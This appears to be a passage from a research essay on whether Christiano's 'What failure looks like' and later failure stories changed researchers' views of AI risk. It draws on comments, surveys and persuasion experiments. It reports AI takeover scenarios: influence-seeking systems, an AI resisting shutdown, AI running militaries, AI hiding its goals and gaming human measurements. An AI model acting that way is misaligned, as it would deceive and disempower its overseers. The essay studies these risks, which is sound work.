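| niplav | 2019 Review | The essay was useful for explaining a worry about attention-grabbing software | It put a view into words |
| Rohin Shah | 2019 Review | Part II described the kind of scenario he was trying to avert | It put a view into words, or moved him earlier |

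None of these people wrote that they had expected a sudden takeover until Christiano persuaded them otherwise.

### Ngo's second reading

Ngo went back to the essay to quote the examples of influence-seeking AI he remembered, but on a close reading he found it "all very vague". He could not tell from the passage about a cascade of failures what the systems were doing or which shocks people could recover from. He wondered whether AI would need control of armies or basic infrastructure for the damage to be permanent, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop humans from picking them off one by one.

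Ngo's comment is the clearest testimony of the group because he named the text, the scenario and the direction of the change. He did not say how much his view changed, and he had doubted the scenario's last step since 2019, so rereading the essay may have strengthened an old doubt. The essay does give examples, such as a law enforcement system that defends itself when people try to shut it down, but Ngo may have remembered them as more detailed than they were, which could have made the story more believable to him.

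Ngo returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, which links to Christiano's essay. He wrote that a habit of reasoning with economic abstractions had shaped how the AI safety community, and through it the wider world, thinks about AGI. He named Hanson, Christiano and Shulman as influential examples of people who reason this way. He credited such thinkers with some big successes, such as predicting that AI would spread across society and attract unprecedented investment. But he suspected that they underrate struggles for power, which may matter more once AI can take part in them.

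This is testimony that Christiano's way of thinking mattered, but it is much weaker evidence of the 2019 essay's influence, since Hanson had been reasoning this way since at least 2008.

### Readers who agreed already, and readers who never did

Baumann was glad to see alternatives to the stereotyped image, but he listed different dangers from Christiano's. He worried about breakdowns of cooperation between AI systems, destructive conflicts, and technology that changes human values in ways we would not endorse. He even suggested that it might be best to "dispense with tales of doom altogether."

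The user niplav already suspected that AI was wearing down people's attention, and had cited the essay many times to explain how. But niplav was more sceptical of Part II, because it seemed to require a lot of coordination among AI systems. Niplav argued that each system would gain by turning on humans before the others did, and that an early attempt would warn everyone.

Davis came to understand Part II as Bostrom's treacherous turn spread across many systems. In nominating the essay, Davis praised Christiano for explaining how the "intrinsic risks" might play out if AI had already changed society before any takeover. A reader like this has the same fears as before but can now picture them in a second setting. The reviewer orthonormal instead recommended the essay as a foil to MIRI's research agenda. In this view, it helps readers see that the two camps disagree about whether adapting current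 methods is likely to work, which could be useful to people on either side.

Other readers kept the older view. Hobson accepted that society might slowly adapt to many trusted AI systems that learn by trial and error, and expected them to be about as well aligned as modern capitalism, but he still thought a far more powerful design could take over the world at any point in the process. John Maxwell noted that Christiano's story assumed no FOOM and wrote that he disagreed, "but that's another discussion".

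Researchers have said even less about whether Critch's 2021 story changed their views. The closest statement is the anonymous answer to Bensinger's survey that mentioned the production web, but the respondent did not say whether their estimate had been lower before.

### Rohin Shah's three statements

Shah wrote about these scenarios at several different times, which makes him a better test than most readers. In a 2019 comment under the essay, he said he somewhat expected even Part I "to be solved by default". He thought Christiano was assuming that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, when people could use AI to improve it, as Christiano himself had been proposing.

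Shah's second statement appeared in his newsletter on 8 July 2019, in his opinion on Adamczewski's paper about the shift in arguments. The general argument that motivated him most was that AI will have a large impact, so it is worth some effort to make that impact good. He considered alignment failures without a discontinuity a particularly important case of this. He did not accept that people would simply fix misalignment while AI was still weak, because a slightly misaligned system could be useful enough to keep and hard to repair. He still expected humanity to cope, mostly out of "meta-level faith in humanity", but wanted a concrete account of why the problem would not occur or how people would solve it.

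In his nomination for the 2019 Review, about a year and a half later, Shah agreed with other commenters that the essay was short on detail. But he found its stories "much more compelling" as descriptions of the future than the usual ones, in which everyone ignores the problem. Christiano had made the same distinction in the comments, explaining that he was imagining the most likely ways for people to fail even though they tried to make their AI safe. Shah added that Part II "continues to be" a good abstract description of what he was trying to prevent.

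Shah gave a general reason for his work in the second statement and a particular scenario in the third. His threat model may have changed, and if so the essay is the most likely cause. But he was also answering different questions. In July 2019 he was explaining why he cared about AI, and in the nomination he was explaining why one essay deserved a place among the year's best. The word "continues" suggests that he had thought Part II was a good description for some time.

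None of the three statements gives a probability for either part, and all date from after 17 March 2019. Shah's optimism in 2019 is also compatible with the nomination, since people often work to prevent things they think unlikely. Finding out whether Christiano changed Shah's mind would require something Shah wrote in 2018 about the failures he expected.

### What readers took away

Readers also disagreed about what happens in the story. In Dylan Matthews's 2019 summary for the news site Vox, AI takes nothing by force in either part. In his account of Part I, humans become irrelevant, "agents of machines we created", without necessarily dying out. In Part II, society collapses when the systems it relies on fail, and the machines that remain are good at persuading people and still give advice that some of them follow.

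Carl Shulman thought that Christiano's phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into expecting no armed takeover. He believed that AI systems with bad goals would end up controlling or building the armed forces, and that even a united humanity could not win a war against them. He suspected that Christiano had focused so much on how the world goes wrong that he had left the outcome unclear.

Christiano had left out the robot armies on purpose. He argued that the mistakes that matter happen long before the robots are killing people. He also thought that readers who pictured killer robots would underestimate the alignment problem, because they would feel hopeful once they found a way to stop AI from killing people. He eventually agreed that "there was a miscommunication about the end state" and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he stood by the scene in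 which military leaders issue an order and nobody follows it.

He did not know how Matthews had reached the peaceful version. Matthews might have misunderstood Part II, or he might have made it fit Part I, which Vox described more accurately. Specialists could reach it too. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked why armies mattered at all, since she could imagine AI gaining control mostly by manipulation and getting rid of people as an afterthought.

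Matthews's mistake is in one way good evidence that the essay changed his views. He took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people, which someone who had learned the argument elsewhere would have been unlikely to do. The essay evidently gave him a new picture of AI catastrophe, though not the one Christiano intended.

Christiano was more explicit later, in his 2021 interview with Filan. He said that by default AI systems would run most of the militaries that matter and could easily crush humans, who would be a "tiny minority". He still expected a quiet failure because he didn't think people would resist much, though he thought violent conflict could result if they pushed back hard. He compared humanity to a rich man who gives orders to his subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can never find out who is responsible. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a workshop talk, Christiano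 used "takeover" to mean the total disempowerment of humanity. He described how even AI systems that are only trying to score well on human measurements might join in a takeover, since nobody could lower their scores afterward.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai's warning about vivid stories was part of a longer argument that no single story could cover most of the risk. Dai listed five scenarios that Christiano's essay either left out or did little to bring to mind:

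- AI-powered propaganda makes everyone effectively insane.
- Groups of humans settle the universe with the help of their AIs, and each builds a flawed utopia.
- Companies run by AI merge until one AI controls a whole country's economy and, eventually, the world.
- AIs fix a bad version of human values in place because that makes it easier for them to merge.
- The original sudden takeover happens after all.

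Christiano thought the third and fifth would make the dangers he described worse, and that the others were mostly separate from intent alignment. He had deliberately told a "business as usual" story so that a reader who doubted, say, a fast takeoff could not use that doubt to dismiss the risk altogether.

Dai then admitted to having misread the essay as being about AI risk in general. Dai had missed the sentence that limited it to failures of intent alignment, partly because a display bug had garbled the formatting. If a reader this attentive made that mistake, others probably did too. Dai's remedy was to "really hammer the point" that the story described one risk among many. Christiano did so in his later talk, where he called his scenario the single most likely route to catastrophe but not the only one.

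Established researchers in the August 2020 survey spread their estimates over all the scenarios they were offered, which suggests that Christiano's story did not displace the others in their thinking. It may have been more likely to do so among newcomers and the general public.

### Memory, politeness and silence

In the 2020 discussion that followed his interview, Garfinkel counted himself among the people who had become more sceptical of the classic arguments, and he credited Christiano's 2018 post on takeoff with changing views in the community. He came closer than anyone to saying that Christiano influenced him, though with an argument rather than a story. But he admitted to being "a bit fuzzy on what my own views were" only a few years earlier, which shows how unreliable memories of the period can be.

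He also remembered people seriously asking whether it made sense to start a doctorate in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before they finished. The colleague who replied was describing the same community over roughly the same three years, but could not recall anyone suggesting this in earnest, only a joke that there would be plenty of time.

People may also be kinder in public than in private. Christiano was a prominent researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and many of his readers could expect to work with him or apply to his funders, though Ngo and Shulman were willing to criticise him anyway. More importantly, people can sincerely praise an essay without having followed it. In 2023 Erich Grunewald called the essay terrific "still now four years later", but in the same comment he asked about its central argument, which looked circular. Systems seemed to seek influence because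 training rewards it, and training seemed to reward it because it brings influence. Christiano answered with the example of an AI that wants paperclips in the distant future. It would work out that it has to do well in training to get them, so training would keep it.

Unmoved readers had little reason to write anything. The same colleague had shared an office for months with people whose views on AI risk seemed badly mistaken, and had never discussed the subject with them. Readers whom the essay did persuade may have been quiet too. If each of them had a one-in-five chance of saying so in a comment, and five of the 31 commenters had been persuaded, there would be a 33% chance that none of them mentioned it. If 15 had been persuaded, the chance would be only about 4%. The lack of such comments is therefore decent evidence that the essay didn't persuade many of the commenters, but hardly any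 evidence that it didn't persuade a few. It is also weak evidence about the much larger number of people who read the essay without commenting.

Interviewers could ask researchers what changed their views, but they usually ask what researchers believe now. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, asked how the community might prevent a catastrophe, which research would reduce the risk most and what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer asked participants to answer from their own picture of the world as far as possible, without deferring to others. That makes sense for gathering independent opinions, but it discourages participants from mentioning who influenced them.

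### Karnofsky's account of changing his mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, has published a much fuller account of how his views changed than any of Christiano's commenters. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises how he went from being sceptical of work on AI risk to advocating it. The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, goes through the change almost year by year.

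It begins with his earlier views and links to documents he wrote in 2011 and 2012, so readers do not have to trust his memory. He had first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and noticed that hardly any experts endorsed them. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. His best guess was that future AI would be a tool that answers questions rather than something that acts on goals of its own.

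After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met people who worked in machine learning and found that their colleagues mostly had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In June 2014 he wrote that the lack of activity was probably a mistake. His "most dramatic update" came the following month with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, only clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools.

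Karnofsky also listed other causes. A conference in early 2015 further convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. Excitement about deep learning and reinforcement learning made him think that goal-directed AI might be easier to build than tool AI. He had come to view effective altruism more favourably, and MIRI had become better run. He described his change of mind as a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on AI risk.

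Karnofsky's account lets a reader roughly separate the book's effect from the effects of the conference and of progress in AI, which nobody can do with a comment such as Shah's. But he was not sure why he had started to think harder about MIRI in 2011, and he wrote about some of his early views nine years after forming them.

Other people's reactions to the book influenced Karnofsky more than its arguments, which he already knew. Christiano's essay could have influenced researchers in the same way. niplav read it only after seeing people refer to it in several places, and some researchers may have begun to take gradual scenarios seriously because colleagues they respected kept citing them. Those researchers could honestly report that reading the essay had not changed their views.

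## Direct tests of whether reading changes credences

Testimony like Karnofsky's comes from people who chose to explain themselves. A few organisations have instead asked people for a probability, given them something to read or someone to argue with, and then asked again. Their results help set a prior on whether "What failure looks like" changed minds. If good writing often shifts well-informed readers' estimates by a lot, Christiano's essay probably did so for some of its readers, but if such shifts are rare, the claim needs stronger evidence.

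### Paying for essays that change minds

In its AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that would change how its staff thought about AI. Entrants addressed either how likely AGI was by 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts. The judges' own estimates for the second question ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so many of them could have changed their estimates substantially.

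*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named six winners from 135 submissions. When a reader asked how much the winning essays had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even for the staff who had judged the contest. He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to their own worldview.

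The contest was a favorable test of persuasion, because the judges picked six essays out of 135 largely for their effect on the judges' beliefs. Those beliefs could still have changed by less than "a ton", but Open Philanthropy published no estimates from before and after. All six winners were arguments rather than stories, which is the kind of essay that questions about probabilities tend to attract. One inferred from interest rates that financial markets did not expect advanced AI soon, and another put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%. Many of Christiano's readers, by contrast, already doubted the sudden-takeover scenario. It should be easier to move people in a direction they are already going, although much of an essay's effect is then to put into words what they already think.

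Open Philanthropy considered a report on a forecasting tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and gave it a separate $75,000 prize, more than any essay received. The report largely recorded what other thoughtful people believed and why.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They forecast dozens of risks, explained their reasoning to each other, and could earn money by persuading others.

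In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger and colleagues suspected that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a forecast can't be checked for decades.

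Participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details of the question, and never getting to know their team, which was mostly anonymous usernames. People who read Christiano's essay usually knew who he was and had chosen to read him, so the tournament probably understates how much a trusted colleague can change someone's mind.

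The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more contact. Over eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI discussed the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's essay series "The Most Important Century". Each participant had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks, and most sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts.

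| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters and two domain experts | AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 (and one who corrected a typo) | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

Each median moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting value, which left most of the gap. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments in roughly the terms the other side used, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the shift was so small. Scholars in such collaborations on other subjects report a little more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described a change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated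 to classify.

The reasons participants gave for changing their estimates are more informative than the medians. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited how policymakers and the public responded after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited an argument about evidence, the rate at which other species died out after humans arrived. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but expected to change their minds if AI systems showed dangerous behaviour in practice. These responses fit the common-cause explanation.

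Nobody in the collaboration tested a failure story directly, but two of the concerned participants mentioned stories when asked for the sceptics' best arguments. One wrote that a story showing how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". The other listed the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying". A detailed failure story would answer only the second complaint.

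The collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe also left out much of what Christiano described. It counted only human extinction or a permanent collapse to a tiny population or economy, and the measurement scenario requires neither. A sceptic fully convinced by Part I would therefore have had no reason to change their forecast. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe after moving some probability to an AI takeover that fell outside the institute's definition.

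The two sides were much closer on broader questions. They gave median estimates of 30% and 40% that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad within a thousand years. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to see whether their own peers changed their minds. This matches Karnofsky's experience with Bostrom's book. In the concerned group, which most closely resembles alignment researchers, five of the eleven members did not change their estimate.

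### Newcomers move more than experts

A better comparison would separate people who know the arguments from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard book talk, taken before and after the event. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a physicist, then raised counterarguments in a conversation that lasted about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

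The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Among the rest, prior knowledge made a large difference:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
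| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

There was no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 20% of experts who moved down were two people. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. But that pressure should have affected everyone in the room, so it doesn't easily explain why people who already knew the subject moved less.

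Changes in the general public's estimates can also be mostly noise. In AI Impacts' 2024 poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer.

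One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It came third from last at raising estimates but was rated the third most compelling. In an earlier round, the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. AI Impacts called the poll small and scrappy, but it shows that a change of a point or two can easily come from the way people fill in a form. Alignment researchers have thought about their estimates for longer and are probably less erratic, although the low confidence they reported in the 2020 survey suggests that some of their answers were rough too.

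### Stories compared with arguments

In 2022 Vael Gates and colleagues asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate the same eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading conferences, rated how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts on how AI systems change as they grow ranked first. A talk by Gates about what AI researchers think of the risk tied for second with Sam Bowman's essay for researchers who work on language. John Schulman's review of common arguments about alignment and a short piece by Stuart Russell tied for the next place. Christiano's 2019 talk on current work in alignment followed, then an essay by Ajeya Cotra, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith came last.

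Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman wrote for fellow machine-learning researchers, and Steinhardt's posts were among the more technical pieces. Cotra's essay came closest to a story. It explains the alignment problem through a child who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest candidates from schemers. Carlsmith's talk was a philosophical argument in several steps. Readers complained about philosophy, speculation and a focus on extinction, and asked for empirical evidence.

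This ranking doesn't establish that stories persuade less than arguments, because Carlsmith's argument ranked below Cotra's story, and the pieces differed in subject as well as form. The most popular pieces also contained less about catastrophe. The questionnaire measured agreement, not changes of mind, and someone can agree with a cautious essay without learning anything from it. Gates and colleagues noted that effective altruists tend to like the work of Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith. Alignment researchers might therefore have ranked the pieces very differently.

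A story like Cotra's can apparently alarm people outside the field. After reading a three-minute article based on her example, 52% of Wilson's subjects said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. But the study was a small pilot without a comparison group, and it relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed, which Graham and Coppock found unreliable.

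*ARGUS* (2026) provides much larger-scale evidence in favour of stories. It covers 963,253 comments from online discussions where people can mark a reply that changed their mind. After adjusting for comment length and differences between commenters, the odds of changing someone's mind were 1.86 times as high for comments that told a story. If 5% of the other comments changed someone's mind, about 9% of the stories would have. The data are observational, so people may tell stories more often on subjects where minds change easily. People who invite strangers to argue with them may also be more open to persuasion than a researcher with years invested in a threat model.

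Experiments can remove the first of those problems. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories that participants wrote with an AI's help about their own lives after a disaster or policy change. They randomly assigned people to write such a story, read a fixed story by an expert, or write with the AI about something unrelated. One experiment, with 1,007 people, concerned cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, concerned cyberattacks on satellites.

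The personal stories made both risks feel much closer, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing. Attitudes to policy changed by 0.67 standard deviations for satellites but by only 0.10 for science funding, too little to distinguish from chance. On science funding, people who knew little about the subject changed their attitudes somewhat, but there was almost no effect on those who knew more. On satellites, even the better-informed group changed their attitudes.

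A vivid story can therefore bring a danger to mind without changing what a person believes should be done about it. The same could be true of Christiano's essay and readers like Davis. But alignment researchers knew about AI risk in general and not necessarily about his particular scenarios, so they may only partly fit the well-informed group. The comparison was also between two kinds of story, not a story and an argument.

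Two smaller tests were about AI. In a survey experiment from March 2024 that UC Merced described, people read that experts expected AI to threaten many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given near dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant ones. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reported a pilot with 42 members of a LessWrong channel, about half of whom first read about a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China. It tentatively found that the scenario made them think cooperation more likely. The pilot's participants were probably more like Christiano's readers than those in the other experiments were, but 42 people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the questions were not about the causes of an AI catastrophe.

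### What starting odds to use

The earlier illustration of how strong citations and dated records are as evidence started from a 50% chance that the essay had caused a researcher's change of view. The Harvard survey suggests a lower starting chance. Among people who knew a great deal about the subject, 22% raised their estimate after an hour with an advocate. If Christiano's essay led 22 out of every 100 researchers to lower their estimate for a sudden takeover, it would account for at most 22 of the 69 out of 100 who had lowered theirs in the 2020 survey, or 32%.

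If the probability that the essay caused a particular researcher's change starts at 32%, a citation raises it to only 35%, using the same likelihood ratios as before. A dated record naming the essay as the reason raises it to 82%.

The 22% could easily be too high or too low, because it comes from seven people who had volunteered to hear the speaker and answered minutes after he finished. Christiano's readers had more than a year before the survey to reread the essay, hear colleagues discuss it and watch AI develop, and many of them trusted his judgement. Soares wanted his audience to think a catastrophe more likely, whereas a reader could accept Christiano's scenarios by dividing the same total risk differently. None of these tests measured how people divide that risk among scenarios.

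## The same tests on the essays of 2025

The two failure-story essays of early 2025 push readers in opposite directions. Readers persuaded by *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) should give a larger conditional share to slow losses of control, while those persuaded by *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) should give a larger share to a fast takeover by misaligned AI.

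Kulveit and Kokotajlo both commented on "What failure looks like" in 2019, so their 2025 essays pass the hoop test for Christiano's influence. But Kokotajlo had compared Part II to Bostrom's story, and his own essay is closer to Bostrom's than to Christiano's, because the danger in it comes from a leading company's AI that improves very fast and hides its goals.

### Losing control without a takeover

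Kulveit and colleagues thought societies serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and boycotting, but more because economies, states and cultures can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy and pay for labour about 60%, so companies need people as customers and as staff. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A company or country that keeps humans in charge out of principle will then tend to lose ground to one that doesn't.

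Kulveit and colleagues argued that if governments taxed AI and paid everybody an income, this would only move the problem from the economy to the state. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work needs their cooperation. If citizens depend on state payments instead, they lose that leverage and the state gains leverage over them. People might stay rich but lose their influence, or AI might outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. Either could happen without any AI system disobeying its owner.

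The essay explains a mechanism more than it tells a story, and at least one of its authors expected events to go differently. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that gradual disempowerment would most likely go on for a while, perhaps until machines ran much of the military, and that a coup or some other fast loss of power would then probably follow. He and his co-authors had wanted to show that humans could end up in a similar position even without such an event. Christiano had made a similar concession about Part I, and the same measurement problem applies here, since a survey respondent who agreed with Duvenaud completely could put the probability under either a gradual loss of control or a takeover.

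### Who was already worried

The term "gradual human disempowerment" was in use before January 2025. The safety organisation FAR AI interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and its summary, *Big Picture AI Safety*, lists the term among the threats they raised. Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the story in which misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

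Alex Turner, one of the two, expected a complicated mixture of job losses, shifts in wealth and a gradual loss of human control. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that hardly needs people, with humans confined to something like a wildlife preserve. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at around 5%. She pointed out that being able to work limits how poor the average person can get, which is close to the economic part of Kulveit's argument. David Krueger, who blamed humanity's failure to coordinate, later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

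The phrase may have been the interviewer's own. The interviewer also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and could not get anyone from MIRI. The interviews are good evidence that the idea was circulating, but not of how common it was.

Some AI researchers outside the safety field had the same worry. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers around the world what one thing most worried them about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists the topics of the 3,718 answers. About 37 people (1%) mentioned a loss of human agency or meaning, and one wrote of the "eventual disempowerment of humans".

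Kulveit and colleagues traced the worry to Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks, which included a slow erosion of human values, and to Christiano, Critch and others. They quoted Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. They also credited Christiano with arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, although the passage they quoted from him ends with "sudden breakdowns". So by 2025, even specialists sometimes remembered mainly the slow half of Christiano's essay.

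Others published similar arguments at about the same time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, groups Kulveit's essay with three other works that it dates to 2025, though one of them, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, had already appeared in 2024. When several people write versions of one idea within about two years, a common cause is more likely. The obvious candidate is the arrival of chatbots that could visibly do office work, but none of these writers' accounts establishes that.

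### Who took the idea up

Much of what followed "Gradual Disempowerment" came from its own authors. Four of the six, Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Kulveit, organised a July 2025 workshop on what a stable society might look like after AGI, held at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. ICML also published the essay's argument as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

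The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on post-AGI civilizational equilibria*, listed speakers from Google, Open Philanthropy and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The keynote speaker was Joe Carlsmith, whose earlier work Kulveit and colleagues had cited as an example of the abrupt scenario. According to notes in Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Carlsmith's talk, "Can goodness compete?", discussed how a society's values can put it at a disadvantage against rivals that don't share them, for example when it refuses to break a moral rule. The talk shows that the subject interested at least one person known for the abrupt scenario, but not that he had come to think the danger more likely.

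A second workshop followed in San Diego in December. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists Alex Tamkin of Anthropic and the economist Anton Korinek on the programme. Korinek had influenced Kulveit and colleagues rather than the reverse, since they had relied on his 2018 paper with Joseph Stiglitz for the claim that AI may replace workers outright.

The organisers did not think they had solved much. One wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that there was still "basically no plan or positive vision", and worried that the event would make it look as if experts were calmly handling the situation. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud spoke of the need to "begin building a new field of research".

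The strongest use of "Gradual Disempowerment" at a major lab is Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations. Two of the study's four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written the essay. The study is good evidence that they acted on their own argument and got access to a lab's data, but weaker evidence that the essay persuaded anyone at Anthropic.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a risk model from August 2025, is better evidence of how other readers used the argument. It bases one of its flowcharts on a gradual disempowerment scenario in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and in the end they can't afford to live. By the grading used for the older essays, the argument counts here as the source of a scenario. However, the flowchart includes only the economic part of the argument and leaves out Duvenaud's reasons for doubting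 that governments would step in.

Douglas noticed a similar simplification. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Raymond D, 2025), he wrote that some readers had taken the essay mainly as a claim about competition, possibly an elaboration of Christiano's "greedy patterns". He objected that society already contains influence-seeking patterns that don't depend on machine learning, and that some technologies, such as certain drugs, harm people without giving anyone a competitive edge. A reader who missed this might think that controlling competition would solve the whole problem. He offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent to him, which suggests he thought too few people were working on the subject.

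Other projects were under way by then or soon after. Duvenaud has pointed to a planned index of how much agency people are losing, and to language models trained only on text from before a certain date, which researchers could use to test how well AI forecasts social change. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) names four organisations that work on the risk or at least mention it. Some of the essay's authors work at two of them, the AI Objectives Institute and Kulveit's group in Prague. The other two describe the danger as "enfeeblement".

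### What funders asked for

Funders' calls for proposals are a harder test of the essay's influence than workshops its authors ran. Four calls from 2026 are relevant: Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, and a Schmidt Sciences programme announced in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.

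| Funder | What it wanted | Connection to "Gradual Disempowerment" |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Ways to stop a small group gaining lasting control through AI, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year | Shares the worry that governments could stop depending on their citizens, but its statement of the problem does not name the essay |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Research on the risks of many AI agents interacting | Names three papers that inspired the call, all of them different ones |
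| Foresight Institute | Among other things, evidence on when human control over AI helps, under the heading "Human Empowerment" | Close in subject, but its description of this strand does not name the essay |
| Schmidt Sciences | Research on trustworthy AI, beginning with how to characterise and forecast misalignment | Its first aim concerns a different threat |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's omission of the essay is the most informative. Besides the three papers, the foundation credited 13 earlier works, including Drexler's 2019 report and Critch and Krueger's research agenda. Ammann worked at ARIA, the British research agency that helped fund the call, so some of the people involved probably knew the essay. Jacobs's test of silence applies well here because the funders set out to name their intellectual sources. The essay may still have influenced individual staff members without being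 listed.

Longview's call used the same premise to support a different threat model. Longview's staff argued that anyone who wanted to centralise power used to need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and judges, any of whom could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues had made a similar point about states that need their citizens, but Longview was worried about a person or small group using AI to seize lasting power, known in the field as AI-enabled human takeover. One of the call's 12 priority areas did cover the possibility that governments would come to live on income from AI and lose their financial tie to citizens.

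### One reader's account

Few people have said that "Gradual Disempowerment" changed their work, at least outside its group of authors. The clearest example is Jason Collins, who compiled the reading list after taking an introductory course on AI strategy in 2026. Collins had argued for handing more decisions to AI, because statistical prediction often beats human judgement. During the course's weekly discussions, Collins "went down the rabbit hole of gradual disempowerment" and came to see how competition could push humans out of decisions altogether.

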